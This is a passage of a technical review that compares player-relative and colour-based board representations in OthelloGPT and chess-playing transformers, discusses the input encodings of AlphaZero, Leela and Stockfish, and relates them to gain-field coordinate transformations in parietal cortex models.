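The untrained baseline of 34% to 37% is oddly low. A probe that always answered "empty" would score about 47%, and Li and colleagues' linear probes scored more than 70% on an untrained network, so the low baseline may reflect a poorly fitted probe. The difference in accuracy between colour and ownership labels doesn't depend on this baseline, and it also appears in another network. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own eight-layer model and found accuracies of at most 75.8% for colour and 99.5% for ownership.

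### Why the linear colour probe fails

With black as +1 and white as −1, the relabelling described earlier is owner = colour × turn. Multiplying both sides by turn gives colour = owner × turn, because turn squared is always 1. A network that stores owner and turn therefore has all the information needed to determine colour, but recovering it takes a multiplication:

| Owner | Turn | Colour |
|---|---|---|
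| +1 (mine) | +1 (Black) | +1 (black) |
| −1 (yours) | −1 (White) | +1 (black) |
| +1 (mine) | −1 (White) | −1 (white) |
| −1 (yours) | +1 (Black) | −1 (white) |

No weighted sum of owner and turn can separate black discs from white ones. Suppose that a · owner + b · turn + c were positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. Adding the sums for the two black rows gives 2c, which would have to be positive, but adding the sums for the two white rows also gives 2c, which would have to be negative.

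A weighted sum could get three of the four rows right, but ordinary training wouldn't produce it. If the four rows are equally common, colour is uncorrelated with owner and with turn, so the standard training loss is lowest when both weights are zero and the probe gives black and white equal probability.

Nanda suspects that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe read owner and turn from the network and computed their product itself, which a probe with a hidden layer can do. If so, the probe's high score showed that the network contained the necessary information but was misleading about its format.

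The colour probe's score of about 75% also has a simple explanation. The following is a calculation, not a measurement. Suppose a probe always recognises empty squares and guesses the colour of every disc. If a share e of the squares is empty, its accuracy is:

accuracy = e + (1 − e)/2 = (1 + e)/2

With half the squares empty, this gives 75%. Over the first 59 moves of a full 60-move game, an average of 34 of the 64 squares are occupied, so e, the fraction of empty squares, is 0.47 and the accuracy is 73.4%. The linear colour probes of Nanda and colleagues and of Hazineh and colleagues scored only one or two points higher. Li and colleagues' best linear probe scored 79.6%, so it must have picked up some colour information.

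Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe's score with a "floor", the score that simple features of the input can already achieve. For Othello, the floor comes from where the players placed discs, ignoring all flips. The linear colour probe scored 0.745, below its floor of 0.768, while the ownership probe scored 0.986 against a floor of 0.808. A perfect score is possible because the moves fully determine the board, so the ownership probe covers about 93% of the distance between its floor and the maximum.

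### How the network works out who owns each disc

Empty squares are easy to identify, because a square is empty until someone plays on it. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier positions in the sequence, pass on which squares players have played on. For each played square, the output of the first layer's heads points almost directly away from the probe's "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86. A probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before these heads acted and 98.9% afterwards.

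To assign the discs to owners, the network has to identify who played each move. The latest move is the opponent's, the one before it is the player's own, and so on back through the game. Nanda and colleagues found heads that attend only to every second move, some to the player's own moves and others to the opponent's. This pattern is the same for both players, so a head can sort moves into "mine" and "yours" without information about colour. Hazineh and colleagues classified all the heads in their network and found that those in the third layer were divided almost equally between the two types. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, also found that most heads are of one type or the other.

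A disc can change sides after it is placed, so knowing who placed it isn't enough to tell whose it is now. Nanda and colleagues found another linear feature that marks the discs flipped by the latest move. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 75% in the earliest layer to 97% in the later ones. When they subtracted this feature's direction for a disc that had just flipped, the network mostly predicted moves as if the disc had not flipped.

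In a player-relative code, a flipped disc keeps its label. Suppose Black plays and turns over one white disc. Before the move, the disc was "yours" from Black's point of view. Afterwards it is black and White is to move, so it is still "yours". The other discs already on the board change label because the player to move has changed. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, see this alternation in their plots and attribute it to the labelling convention.

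A program that updates a stored board after every move would have to do extra work to relabel nearly every disc when the turn changes. A transformer instead works out who owns each disc afresh at each position in the sequence, using the moves so far, so the change of turn need not add any computation.

Some neurons follow recognisable rules. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) describe a second-layer neuron that fires when the latest move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It shifts the labels for B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". That is correct if the opponent has just captured the line, but the neuron's rule only roughly indicates whether a capture has taken place.

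Other neurons use the completed board representation to identify legal moves. The neuron that started Nanda's investigation fires when C0 is empty, D1 is "theirs" and E2 is "mine" (Nanda numbers the rows from 0). The three squares lie on a diagonal, so playing C0 would capture D1. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for such rules by training decision trees to predict a neuron's activity from the ownership of particular squares. Short trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer.

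Singh and colleagues then disabled the neurons for a chosen pattern. When squares near the centre are excluded, the predicted probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different pattern did. So the neurons do what their rules describe, but the network usually has other ways to predict the move.

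### Editing the board

Li and colleagues had shown that the stored board affects the network's predictions. They adjusted the activations step by step until their nonlinear probe decoded a changed disc, and the predicted moves changed to match. Nanda and colleagues replaced this procedure with a single addition at every layer. To turn an opposing disc into one of the player's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream.

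They tested 1,000 positions and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missing legal moves and predicted illegal ones as errors. Without an edit, the network averaged 2.72 errors per position. Adding the vector reduced this to 0.10, slightly below the 0.12 for the step-by-step method. For edits that removed a disc, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

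The vector stands for a black disc on Black's turns and a white disc on White's. If later layers had used a colour code, adding the vector should have had opposite effects for the two players. The average of 0.10 makes that unlikely, provided the test positions included both players' turns.

Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time, which shows where the network uses its representation of the board. Edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had almost no effect, even though the probe was 99.5% accurate there. A linear probe could also read the board from one-layer networks, but editing the board representation did not steer their moves. A four-layer network with one head per layer behaved much like the full model.

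The two teams disagree somewhat about the late game. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network may rely on surface statistics at that stage, because few moves remain possible. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 the network often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completes the board, which also suggests a shortcut. But their edits to the board representation still worked late in the game, cutting the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. They edited every layer at once, which may explain why they saw effects that the single-layer edits missed. The network probably uses both the board representation and shortcuts in the late game.

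### When a player has to pass

Players normally alternate, so Black makes the odd-numbered moves and White the even-numbered ones. But if White passes, Black moves twice in a row, and White then makes the odd-numbered moves. After the pass, a network that labels discs by counting moves would mix up "mine" and "yours", while one that tracks whose turn it is would not.

The two kinds of code differ only if the list of moves leaves out passes. Li and colleagues' vocabulary of 60 squares has no token for a pass. Nanda mentions a special token for passing, but says that one can "basically ignore" passes. The pass token never appears in the 990,623 games that Cao and colleagues used, and the same colour moves twice in a row instead. Cao and colleagues therefore replay each game to determine whose turn it is. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) includes a skip token in its vocabulary.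 If that token takes the passing player's place in the sequence, counting tokens still gives the right player.

An unmarked pass may cause trouble. Nanda and colleagues labelled black discs "mine" at odd steps and white discs "mine" at even steps, so after one unmarked pass the labels are wrong for every disc. The same problem affects the alternating attention heads, because counting back in twos across the pass assigns all the earlier moves to the wrong player.

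OthelloGPT's top prediction is illegal only once in 10,000 positions. If passes that the move sequence doesn't mark affect more positions than that, the network must usually be able to tell whose turn it is. It would still be unclear whether the stored board also follows the turn or whether later layers correct for the pass.

A direct test would take positions after an unmarked pass and check whether the ownership probe's outputs match the real turn or the odd–even count. No study of OthelloGPT seems to have reported one. The closest result comes from Cao and colleagues, whose linear probe was 99.4% accurate over all positions with labels based on the real turn. Nanda and colleagues got 99.6% with labels based on counting. Assuming that passes are about equally common in the two sets of games, both scores can be this high only if the two ways of labelling rarely disagree. Accuracy over all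 positions therefore can't show which one the network uses.

Cao and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to sort moves into four equally common classes: legal, on an occupied square, capturing nothing, and legal only for the other player. It was right 77.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The activations therefore carry information about which player could legally move to a square, though the team left out positions where a player has to pass.

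Nanda and colleagues noticed that their probes became less accurate towards the end of the game. They suggest that the network either doesn't need the full board by then or struggles to compute it. Wrong labels after passes could also contribute, and testing the same positions with labels based on whose turn it actually is would show how much.

### A search for a second copy

In an appendix to their 2025 paper, Singh and colleagues asked whether the network stores the board more than once. They trained an ownership probe on the sixth layer and got 99.4% accuracy. They then removed each square's probe directions from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. Its accuracy was 33%. They take this as chance for three labels, and so as evidence that the network stores the board only once.

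A probe that always answered "empty" should score higher than this, so unless the team weighted the three labels equally, the second probe may not have trained well. The test could also detect only linearly readable copies in one layer, but it gave no sign of a backup.

### Other networks and other rules

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports training seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral and LLaMA-2, and finding that they learned similar features of the board. This makes it less likely that a board representation is peculiar to the original network, although similar features don't by themselves show whether the models label pieces by colour or relative to the player to move.

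Chawla and colleagues used variants of Othello. In one, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a captured line. In another, captured discs disappear, and a player may move to any square next to one of their own discs. A third keeps the normal rules but scrambles the words for the squares. The team trained networks on single games and on mixtures of games, and linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were accurate in every game.

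In networks that had learned two games, the probe directions for one game could be used to edit the network's representation of the board in the other, almost as well as that game's own probe. When the words were scrambled, the two sets of directions looked unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.03. A single rotation in each layer raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way.

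The ownership code in Chawla and colleagues' experiments doesn't depend on Othello's exact capturing rule or on the names of the squares. The experiments are less informative about why networks code ownership rather than colour, because the paper reports no colour probes for comparison and all the variants treat the two players alike. A game with different rules for Black and White would be a harder test.

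### Relative owners on fixed squares

The Othello code is relative in only one respect. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, separated it into a part for location and a part for ownership. An ordinary linear probe learns 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each label, and combines them:

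score(square, label) = rᵀ B f

The probe computes the matrix B as weighted sums of the network's activations. B records each square's label in the current position. The three label vectors are the same for every square, and the square vectors are the same for both players.

This probe, which uses 52 numbers per square and two per label, was 99% accurate with 58% as many parameters as the linear probe. One of the two label dimensions separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separates the player's discs from the opponent's. Edits made with this probe's vectors were about as effective as edits made with the linear probe, even when they changed several squares at once.

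The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among the vectors are its neighbours on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares explains 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors are. Part of this comes from the game positions, since neighbouring squares tend to hold related discs. When Lee and colleagues replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same positions, the distance between squares explained 24% of the variation.

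These locations do not depend on the player to move. One vector for D3 works on both players' turns, which would not be possible if the network stored the board as seen from each player's side of the table. The neurons that detect legal moves are also tied to fixed squares. A commenter on Lin and colleagues' post noted that the network uses separate circuits for separate positions on the board, although it could have used one pattern defined relative to the square in question.

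Lee and colleagues found that OthelloGPT's board directions can be factored into square vectors, which represent fixed locations on the board, and label vectors, which represent the owner relative to the player to move. They do not claim that OthelloGPT itself multiplies these vectors together, or that it keeps them in separate parts of its activations.

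## Player-relative codes in chess, Go and other games

OthelloGPT received only a list of moves, so it learned the distinction between "mine" and "yours" during training. Many other game-playing networks receive a board on which the programmers have already marked each piece as the player's or the opponent's. A probe will find a player-relative code in both kinds of network, but finding one that was already in the input is not evidence that networks tend to learn such codes.

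### A chess model trained on game text

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, to predict the next character in the standard text record of a chess game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The training data was 16 million games from the chess site Lichess. The models were never given a board or the rules, yet 99.6% of the 8-layer model's moves and 99.8% of the 16-layer model's moves were legal.

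Karvonen then trained linear probes to sort each square into 13 classes: empty, or one of the six piece types on either side. The best probes were right on 99.1% of squares for the smaller network and 99.6% for the larger one, compared with about 75% for the same networks with random weights. Following the Othello work, Karvonen trained one group of probes on positions with White to move and another on positions with Black to move, and described the classes as "my pawn", "opponent's pawn" and so on.

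To test whether the networks use this board, Karvonen took 5,000 positions, found the piece the network was about to move in each, and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square. This should make the network play as if the piece were gone. Without the edit, only about 41% of sampled moves were legal on the board with the piece removed, mostly because the network kept moving the missing piece. With the edit, 90.4% were legal for the smaller network and 92.0% for the larger one.

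### When "mine" and "white" are the same label

None of these numbers shows that the code is player-relative. If a probe is trained and tested only on positions with White to move, every white piece is "mine" and every black piece is "the opponent's". The 13 classes contain the same examples under either set of names, so the probe learns the same weights and gets the same score. A network that coded pieces by colour could also reach 99.6%. Training a second group of probes on Black's turns doesn't separate the two codes, because "mine" always means "black" in those positions.

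The interventions also fail to distinguish a player-relative code from a colour code. *chess_llm_interpretability*, the code Karvonen released, labels pieces by colour, and by default its probes read the activations at the full stop after each move number, just before White moves. The intervention script also uses positions with White to move, so the "my pawn" vector it subtracts is equally a "white pawn" vector. Applying that vector on Black's turns would distinguish the two, because it should erase black pawns if the code is player-relative and white pawns if it is based on colour.

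In an earlier blog post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), Karvonen reports accuracies of 98.0% to 99.2% for probes trained on one player's turns, but only 86% for a probe trained with colour labels on every move. If the network stored colour in the same way on both players' turns, the probe trained on every move should have been nearly as accurate as the others.

The drop is also about as large as we would expect from a player-relative code. By the same reasoning as for Othello's colour probe, a probe that recognised every piece's type but guessed its colour would score about 81% with 24 pieces on the board. It could score somewhat higher by using the piece's square to guess its colour, since a pawn on e2 is nearly always white.

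However, this evidence is thin. Karvonen doesn't state which network or layer gave the 86%, and doesn't report an ownership probe trained on both players' turns, like the one Nanda and colleagues had used for Othello. The network might store the board in unrelated directions before White's moves and before Black's, because different characters precede the two players' moves in the text. Pooling the turns would then hurt a probe with either kind of label. An ownership probe that stayed near 99% on pooled turns would rule this out.

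Later work on chess often has the same ambiguity. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained a 12-layer network on moves written as a start square and an end square. They chose colour labels, arguing that White's and Black's strategies are vastly different, but trained separate probes for White's start square, White's end square, Black's start square, Black's end square and promotions. Except for promotions, each probe is used on only one player's moves, so colour and ownership again coincide. The probes peaked at 95% accuracy. After edits that removed a piece, the network put 88.8% of its probability on moves legal on the new board, compared with 41.0% without an edit. The team also found that the weights for a piece such as "white knight" are roughly the sum of the weights from a colour probe and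 a piece-type probe, so the network seems to store a piece's side, whether that means its colour or its owner, separately from its type.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined the 8-layer chess network with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features without using labels. It describes one feature as a knight on f3 "owned by the player to move". But White puts a knight on f3 in most games and Black rarely does, so a feature for white knights on f3 would look much the same. The paper's formal scoring of the features uses piece colour.

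### Colour probes trained on both players' moves

Another set of chess networks gives the opposite impression. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers on human, engine and random games. Their linear probes used colour labels on both players' moves, the combination that fails in Othello. For networks trained only to predict the next token, the probes were right on 84% to 97% of squares. Empty squares inflate these figures, so the team also measured accuracy on only the squares that were occupied or that the probe predicted to be occupied. This accuracy ranged from 60% to 92%, and larger training sets gave higher scores.

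A probe that had to guess colours from a piece's type and square would struggle to reach 92%. Random games would be even harder because pieces wander, yet the network trained on 10 million of them scored 88%. At least some chess networks therefore seem to make colour linearly readable on both players' turns. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the probes got worse at identifying pieces later in the game. This decline could mean that the probes relied partly on where each side's pieces start, or that the networks lose track of the board.

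In *ChessGPT*, a personal project, Gillin (2026) also trained colour-labelled probes on all moves, and they reconstructed most sampled positions perfectly. The player to move was readable with perfect accuracy at every layer. The high scores for piece location mean less than they appear to, because each probe predicts only whether one piece type is on one square. With 24 pieces on the board, always predicting "no" would be right about 97% of the time.

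Even if colour is readable, the networks may not use it to choose their moves. Balogh and Jelasity compared how the last layer's activations would have to change to correct the probe's board with how they would have to change to improve the prediction of the next token. The two directions were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of at most 0.034. The team also trained some networks to output both the coloured board and the next move. Probes on these networks reached 98% to 100% accuracy, but the networks were hardly any better at avoiding illegal moves when an opponent tried to provoke such moves.

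These findings could mean that the network chooses its moves using an ownership code and makes little use of its colour code. They could also mean that the network no longer uses its board representation by the last layer, as happened in Othello, where late edits had almost no effect. Balogh and Jelasity trained no ownership probes, and no chess study seems to have published scores for both ownership and colour labels on the same activations, pooled over both players' turns.

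Keeping track of colour is more useful to a network in chess than in Othello, because chess pieces never change sides and pawns of opposite colours move in opposite directions. A white pawn on e4 attacks d5 and f5, while a black one attacks d3 and f3. Karvonen guesses that the network learns one "program" for choosing moves and reuses it for both players. For knights and rooks, this would only require changing the labels, but for pawns the network would also have to turn the board round or take account of whose turn it is.

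Chess also allows a cleaner test than Othello, because the same board can arise with either player to move. The openings 1.e4 e5 and 1.e3 e5 2.e4 lead to the same board, but White moves next after the first and Black after the second. Researchers could therefore train a probe on boards with one player to move and test it on the same boards with the other to move. Othello has almost no such pairs, because every move adds a disc.

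Go and Connect Four would also be useful for comparing the two labellings. Their pieces never change colour, unlike Othello's, and the players don't move in opposite directions, as they do with pawns in chess. Poker is less suitable because a poker program normally receives only its own cards, so its input is already relative to the player.

### Inputs arranged for the player to move

Programs built to win at board games usually receive the board position instead of a list of moves. The input is often a stack of planes, which are grids the size of the board with a 1 wherever a given kind of piece stands.

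DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero (2017) takes 17 planes as input. Eight show the stones of the player to move, in the current position and the seven before it, and eight show the opponent's stones. The last plane is all ones if Black is to move and all zeros if White is. This colour plane is necessary because of komi, the points that White receives for moving second. If komi is 7.5 and the player to move is 5 points ahead on the board, that player leads by 12.5 points as White but trails by 2.5 as Black. The other 16 planes are identical in the two cases.

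DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) extended the scheme to chess, also orienting the board to the player to move. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, does the same by mirroring the board from top to bottom on Black's turns. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) lists Leela's 112 input planes, which include 12 for the current pieces, planes for the seven previous positions, four for castling rights and one for the side to move. It describes the piece planes as divided by type and colour, but Leela's encoder divides them by type and by whether the piece belongs to the player to move or the opponent.

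The chess engine Stockfish has used an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE) since 2020. Each input to the network represents a combination such as "my king is on g1 and an enemy knight is on f4". One set of inputs describes the position from White's side, and a second set describes it from Black's, with the board turned round. Both sets pass through the same first-layer weights. The engine then joins the two resulting vectors, starting with the vector for the player whose turn it is.

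This arrangement saves time because an ordinary move changes only a few inputs in each set, so Stockfish can update each vector with a few additions and subtractions. A king move takes more work because the king's square is part of every input in its own set. When the turn changes, Stockfish only swaps the order of the two vectors. If it kept only the view of the player to move, nearly every input would change on every turn.

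Other chess networks receive the pieces' colours and have to combine them with the turn to work out which player owns each piece. *RePAIR* (2026) gives its model 12 planes for white and black pieces and a separate plane for the current player. The model in *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) takes as input a line of text that lists the coloured pieces and then states whose turn it is. If researchers found an explicit ownership code inside such a network, it must have been learned in training.

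### One position from Black's side

Suppose White has castled and has a king on g1, a rook on f1 and a pawn on e4. Black has a king on e8, a rook on h8 and a knight on f6, and it is Black's turn. Two transformations can show the board from Black's side. A mirror keeps each file (column) and changes rank (row) r to 9 − r. A half-turn also reverses the files, so a becomes h and e becomes d.

| Piece | Actual square | Label for Black | Square after a mirror | Square after a half-turn |
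|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black king | e8 | mine | e1 | d1 |
| Black rook | h8 | mine | h1 | a1 |
| Black knight | f6 | mine | f3 | c3 |
| White pawn | e4 | opponent's | e5 | d5 |
| White king | g1 | opponent's | g8 | b8 |
| White rook | f1 | opponent's | f8 | c8 |

The code labels every piece by its owner instead of its colour and moves it to a different square. Both the half-turn and the mirror make the player's pawns advance up the board. The half-turn is the rotation from the conversion formula with a heading of 180 degrees, and it matches the view from Black's side. But it puts Black's king on d1, while White's king starts on e1, so the network would have to learn castling twice. The mirror suits chess better because it puts both players' kings on e1 and keeps the kingside on the right, although no real viewpoint produces it.

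The positions of the pieces don't show whether Black may castle, because the king or rook may have moved and come back. The encoder therefore has to supply castling rights separately and relabel them, so that "Black may castle kingside" becomes "I may castle kingside". The input also needs to include any possible en passant capture, repeated positions and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. It doesn't strictly need to include the player's colour, because the mirrored game has the same rules and chess has no komi. The program must then convert the network's move back to the real board. If the network outputs a castling move that takes the king from e1 to g1, the program moves Black's king from e8 to g8.

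### Reading a network with a built-in relative code

A network like Leela flips the board on Black's turns, so a unit attached to "e4" represents e4 when White is to move and e5 when Black is. A researcher who averages the unit's activity over a whole game without undoing the flip will blend the two squares, and may conclude that the unit responds to the centre in general. Stockfish's inputs can be harder to read, because later versions also mirror the board from left to right to keep the king on one half, so "e4" can correspond to e4, d4, e5 or d5.

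Probes can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a researcher probes for a white pawn on the real e4. On White's turns, the answer is in the input cell for "my pawn on e4", and on Black's turns it is in the cell for "opponent's pawn on e5". A linear colour probe will therefore do badly on the raw input, while an ownership probe in the network's own coordinates will be perfect. In OthelloGPT, the same gap between the two probes resulted from what the network learned in training, but here the encoder creates it before the network computes anything.

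If a colour probe fails on the raw input but succeeds in a later layer, the network has learned to convert ownership back into colour using the side-to-move plane. To test whether a network would learn the relative code when its input doesn't supply it, researchers would have to train the same architecture on coloured pieces and a fixed board, as in *RePAIR*'s input, and compare the probes.

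## How gain fields convert one frame into another

The eye registers where an image falls on the retina, but a hand reaching for a cup has to go where the cup is relative to the body. When the eyes turn, the cup's image slides across the retina even though neither the cup nor the body has moved. With the head still, and considering only horizontal angles, the two positions are related by an addition:

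head-centred angle = retinal angle + eye angle

If the cup's image falls 10 degrees to the right of the centre of gaze and the eyes are turned 20 degrees to the right, the cup is 30 degrees to the right of the head's midline. If the image falls in the same place but the eyes are turned 10 degrees to the left, the cup is straight ahead. The eye-centred and head-centred frames are both egocentric.

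Damage to the posterior parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, can disrupt this conversion. Andersen and Zipser (1988), in *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations*, describe patients who cannot reach accurately for things they see, although their visual fields are often normal when tested.

### Recordings from area 7a

Andersen's group recorded from area 7a, part of the posterior parietal cortex, in monkeys whose heads were fixed. They first mapped a neuron's receptive field while the monkey looked straight ahead. They then had the monkey look at nine points and flashed a spot at the same place on the retina each time. If the neuron's response depended only on retinal position, it would have been the same all nine times. One typical neuron responded strongly when the monkey looked 20 degrees up or left, less when it looked straight ahead,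 and not at all when it looked 20 degrees down or right.

There were two possible explanations. The receptive field might be fixed to the head, so that the spot fell inside it at some eye positions and outside it at others. Or the field might move with the eyes while eye position changed the strength of the response. To decide between them, the team tested a whole line of spots through the field at two or more eye positions. The peak stayed at the same place on the retina and only its height changed. Andersen and Zipser therefore model the firing rate as a product:

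firing rate = G(eye position) × W(retinal position)

W is the receptive field and G is the gain field. The team measured complete gain fields for 87 neurons. Eye position had no measured effect on the response to the spot in 16 of them. In 55% of the others, the response rose more or less steadily in one direction of gaze, so G was roughly a tilted plane. The figure was 78% when the team counted all of a neuron's firing, including background activity.

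Turning the eyes also moves the image of the room across the retina, which could have affected the neurons, so the team made many of the recordings in darkness. In a lit room, they used prisms to make the monkey turn its eyes without shifting the background on the retina, and 11 of 12 neurons still showed the effect. Andersen, Bracewell and colleagues found the same scaling in the neighbouring lateral intraparietal area (LIP) in *Eye Position Effects on Visual, Memory, and Saccade-Related Activity* (1990). It affected responses to a target, activity while the monkey remembered the target in the dark, and activity around the saccade, the rapid eye movement that followed.

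The response of a single neuron of this kind is ambiguous. A moderate response could come from a spot in the middle of the receptive field at an unfavourable eye position, or from a spot near the edge at a favourable one. Resolving the ambiguity requires a population of neurons with different receptive fields and gain fields.

### Zipser and Andersen's network

In 1988, Zipser and Andersen trained an artificial network to see how such a population could do the conversion. A 10-by-10 grid of input units covered the retina, with bell-shaped receptive fields spaced 8 degrees apart. Four more input units signalled horizontal and vertical eye position, with activity that rose or fell steadily as the eyes turned. Both groups fed a small hidden layer, which had nine units in one simulation, and the hidden layer fed the output units.

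Each hidden and output unit summed its weighted inputs and passed the total x through an S-shaped function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The correct output was the spot's position relative to the head, in one of two formats. In the monotonic format, an output unit's activity rose or fell steadily with position. In the Gaussian format, each output unit responded to one region of space.

The researchers started with random weights and trained the network by backpropagation, which compares the output with the correct answer on each trial, traces the error back to each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. After about 1,000 trials, the error was smaller than the 8-degree spacing of the retinal units. The hidden units' receptive fields stayed fixed on the retina, and eye position scaled their responses, as in area 7a.

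Andersen and Zipser compared the receptive fields by eye. They sorted those of neurons and hidden units into three classes by the number of peaks, and stressed that the resemblance was qualitative. For the gain fields, Zipser (1989), in *The Back Propagation Technique For Modeling Cortical Computation*, gives percentages:

| Planar or steadily rising gain fields | Area 7a neurons | Hidden units, monotonic output | Hidden units, Gaussian output |
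|---|---|---|---|
| All firing | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Response to the spot only | 55% | 78% | 36% |

The network did not reproduce the gain fields with a peak at one eye position, which made up about a fifth of those recorded.

The match is weaker evidence about learning than it may seem. A hidden unit's activity is S(f(r) + g(e)), where S is the S-shaped function, f(r) is the unit's total input from the retina and g(e) is its total input from the eye-position units. Because S always rises, the response peaks at the retinal position where f peaks, regardless of eye position. If the eye-position units are linear, the unit's total activity must also rise steadily in one direction of gaze. Both features therefore hold for any set of weights, including the random ones before training. Training did make the receptive fields smoother and closer to single-peaked. Zipser notes that three of the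 most complex fields in the published comparison came from untrained units. The network shows that units of this kind are sufficient for the conversion, but its architecture allowed few alternatives.

The S-shaped function also explains how units that only add their inputs can, in effect, multiply them. When the total input is low, S is close to an exponential, and e^(f + g) = e^f × e^g. In the middle of its range, S is nearly straight, so the two inputs simply add, and eye position changes the background activity but not the extra response to the spot. Near the top, S flattens, so a unit that eye position already drives strongly responds little to the spot. Andersen and Zipser found counterparts in area 7a, including neurons whose background activity rose with eye position while their visual response fell.

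### Training with a single reward signal

In backpropagation, each hidden unit receives its own error signal, computed from the weights and errors of the units it feeds. Neuroscientists know of no brain pathway that could deliver such detailed signals. Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan trained a similar network in *AR-P learning applied to a network model of cortical area 7a* (1990) by sending every unit the same reward, a number between 0 and 1 that was higher the closer the output came to the correct position.

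Their hidden and output units either fired or stayed silent, with a probability p that depended on their weighted input. After each trial, the weight from input unit j to unit i changed by:

change = ρ · reward · (x_i − p_i) · x_j + ρλ · (1 − reward) · (1 − x_i − p_i) · x_j

Here x_i is 1 if the unit fired and 0 if it didn't, x_j is the activity of the input unit, and ρ and λ are constants. Suppose a unit had a firing probability of p = 0.6 and fired. If the reward was 1, the first bracket is 0.4 and the weights from active inputs increase, which makes the unit more likely to fire for that input next time. If the reward was 0, the second bracket is −0.6 and those weights decrease. Since λ was only about 0.01, success changed the weights much more than failure did. Because the units fire randomly, their weights come to reflect, over many trials, whether firing tends to raise the reward.

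The network learned the task to any desired accuracy in about as many trials as backpropagation needed, though its error fluctuated more during training. Its hidden units had planar gain fields and large receptive fields like those in area 7a. The gain fields were to be expected given the architecture, so the more informative result is that such a crude signal is enough to learn the conversion.

The reward still depends on knowing the correct answer. Mazzoni and colleagues suggest that an animal could get this reward from the distance by which a reach misses its target. *Self-organising coordinate transformation with peaked and monotonic gain modulation* (Navarro, Mender and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that learns without a teacher. It relies on the fact that primates move their eyes more often than their heads. Retinal images that follow each other closely therefore tend to show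 an object at the same head-centred position, and the learning rule associates inputs that occur close together in time. The standard rule produced head-centred output neurons when the input neurons had peaked gain fields, but failed with the steadily rising gain fields common in areas 7a and LIP. Modified versions of the rule worked with those too.

### Why the conversion needs multiplication

Adding the retinal angle r and the eye angle e gives the head-centred angle r + e, and this is enough to compute output units in the monotonic format. Multiplication becomes necessary when a neuron has to respond to one particular head-centred direction.

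Suppose a neuron should fire most for objects straight ahead of the head. It should respond strongly when r = 20 and e = −20, and when r = −20 and e = 20, because each pair adds up to 0. It should respond weakly when both angles are 20 or both are −20. But no sum of separate retinal and eye signals, f(r) + g(e), can be higher in both straight-ahead cases than in both of the others, for the same reason that no weighted sum of owner and turn gives a disc's colour in Othello.

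Units that multiply the two signals solve the problem. The standard formula for the sine of a sum is:

sin(r + e) = sin r · cos e + cos r · sin e

Each term on the right is a function of retinal position multiplied by a function of eye position, which is the form of a gain field. The left side depends only on head-centred position. In the table, the first two rows have different retinal and eye angles but the same head-centred position. The third row has the same retinal angle as the second.

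| Retinal angle r | Eye angle e | sin r · cos e | cos r · sin e | Sum | Head-centred angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40° | −10° | 0.633 | −0.133 | 0.500 | 30° |
| 10° | 20° | 0.163 | 0.337 | 0.500 | 30° |
| 10° | −10° | 0.171 | −0.171 | 0.000 | 0° |

A downstream neuron that adds the two products with equal weights produces the same output in the first two rows, although each product differs between them. Its weights don't have to change when the eyes move. Two more products give the cosine, since cos(r + e) = cos r · cos e − sin r · sin e, and the sine and cosine together determine the direction. Real firing rates cannot be negative, so a brain would need to add a baseline or use pairs of neurons with opposite tuning.

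This conversion is the rotation from the start of the report, with eye angle in place of heading. Models of the retrosplenial cortex use heading in the same way to convert between egocentric and allocentric frames. Othello's relabelling, owner = colour × turn, is the same operation on a single bit.

### Reading several frames from one population

Sines and cosines give very broad tuning, whereas many neurons respond to a limited region of space. In 1994, Pouget and Sejnowski, in *Spatial Representations in the Parietal Cortex May Use Basis Functions*, proposed that parietal neurons act as basis functions, a set of functions from which weighted sums can approximate almost any other function of the same variables. Each of their model neurons multiplies a bell curve of retinal position by an S-shaped function of eye position:

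h_i = e^(−(r − r_i)² / 2σ²) × 1 / (1 + e^(−(e_x − e_i) / t))

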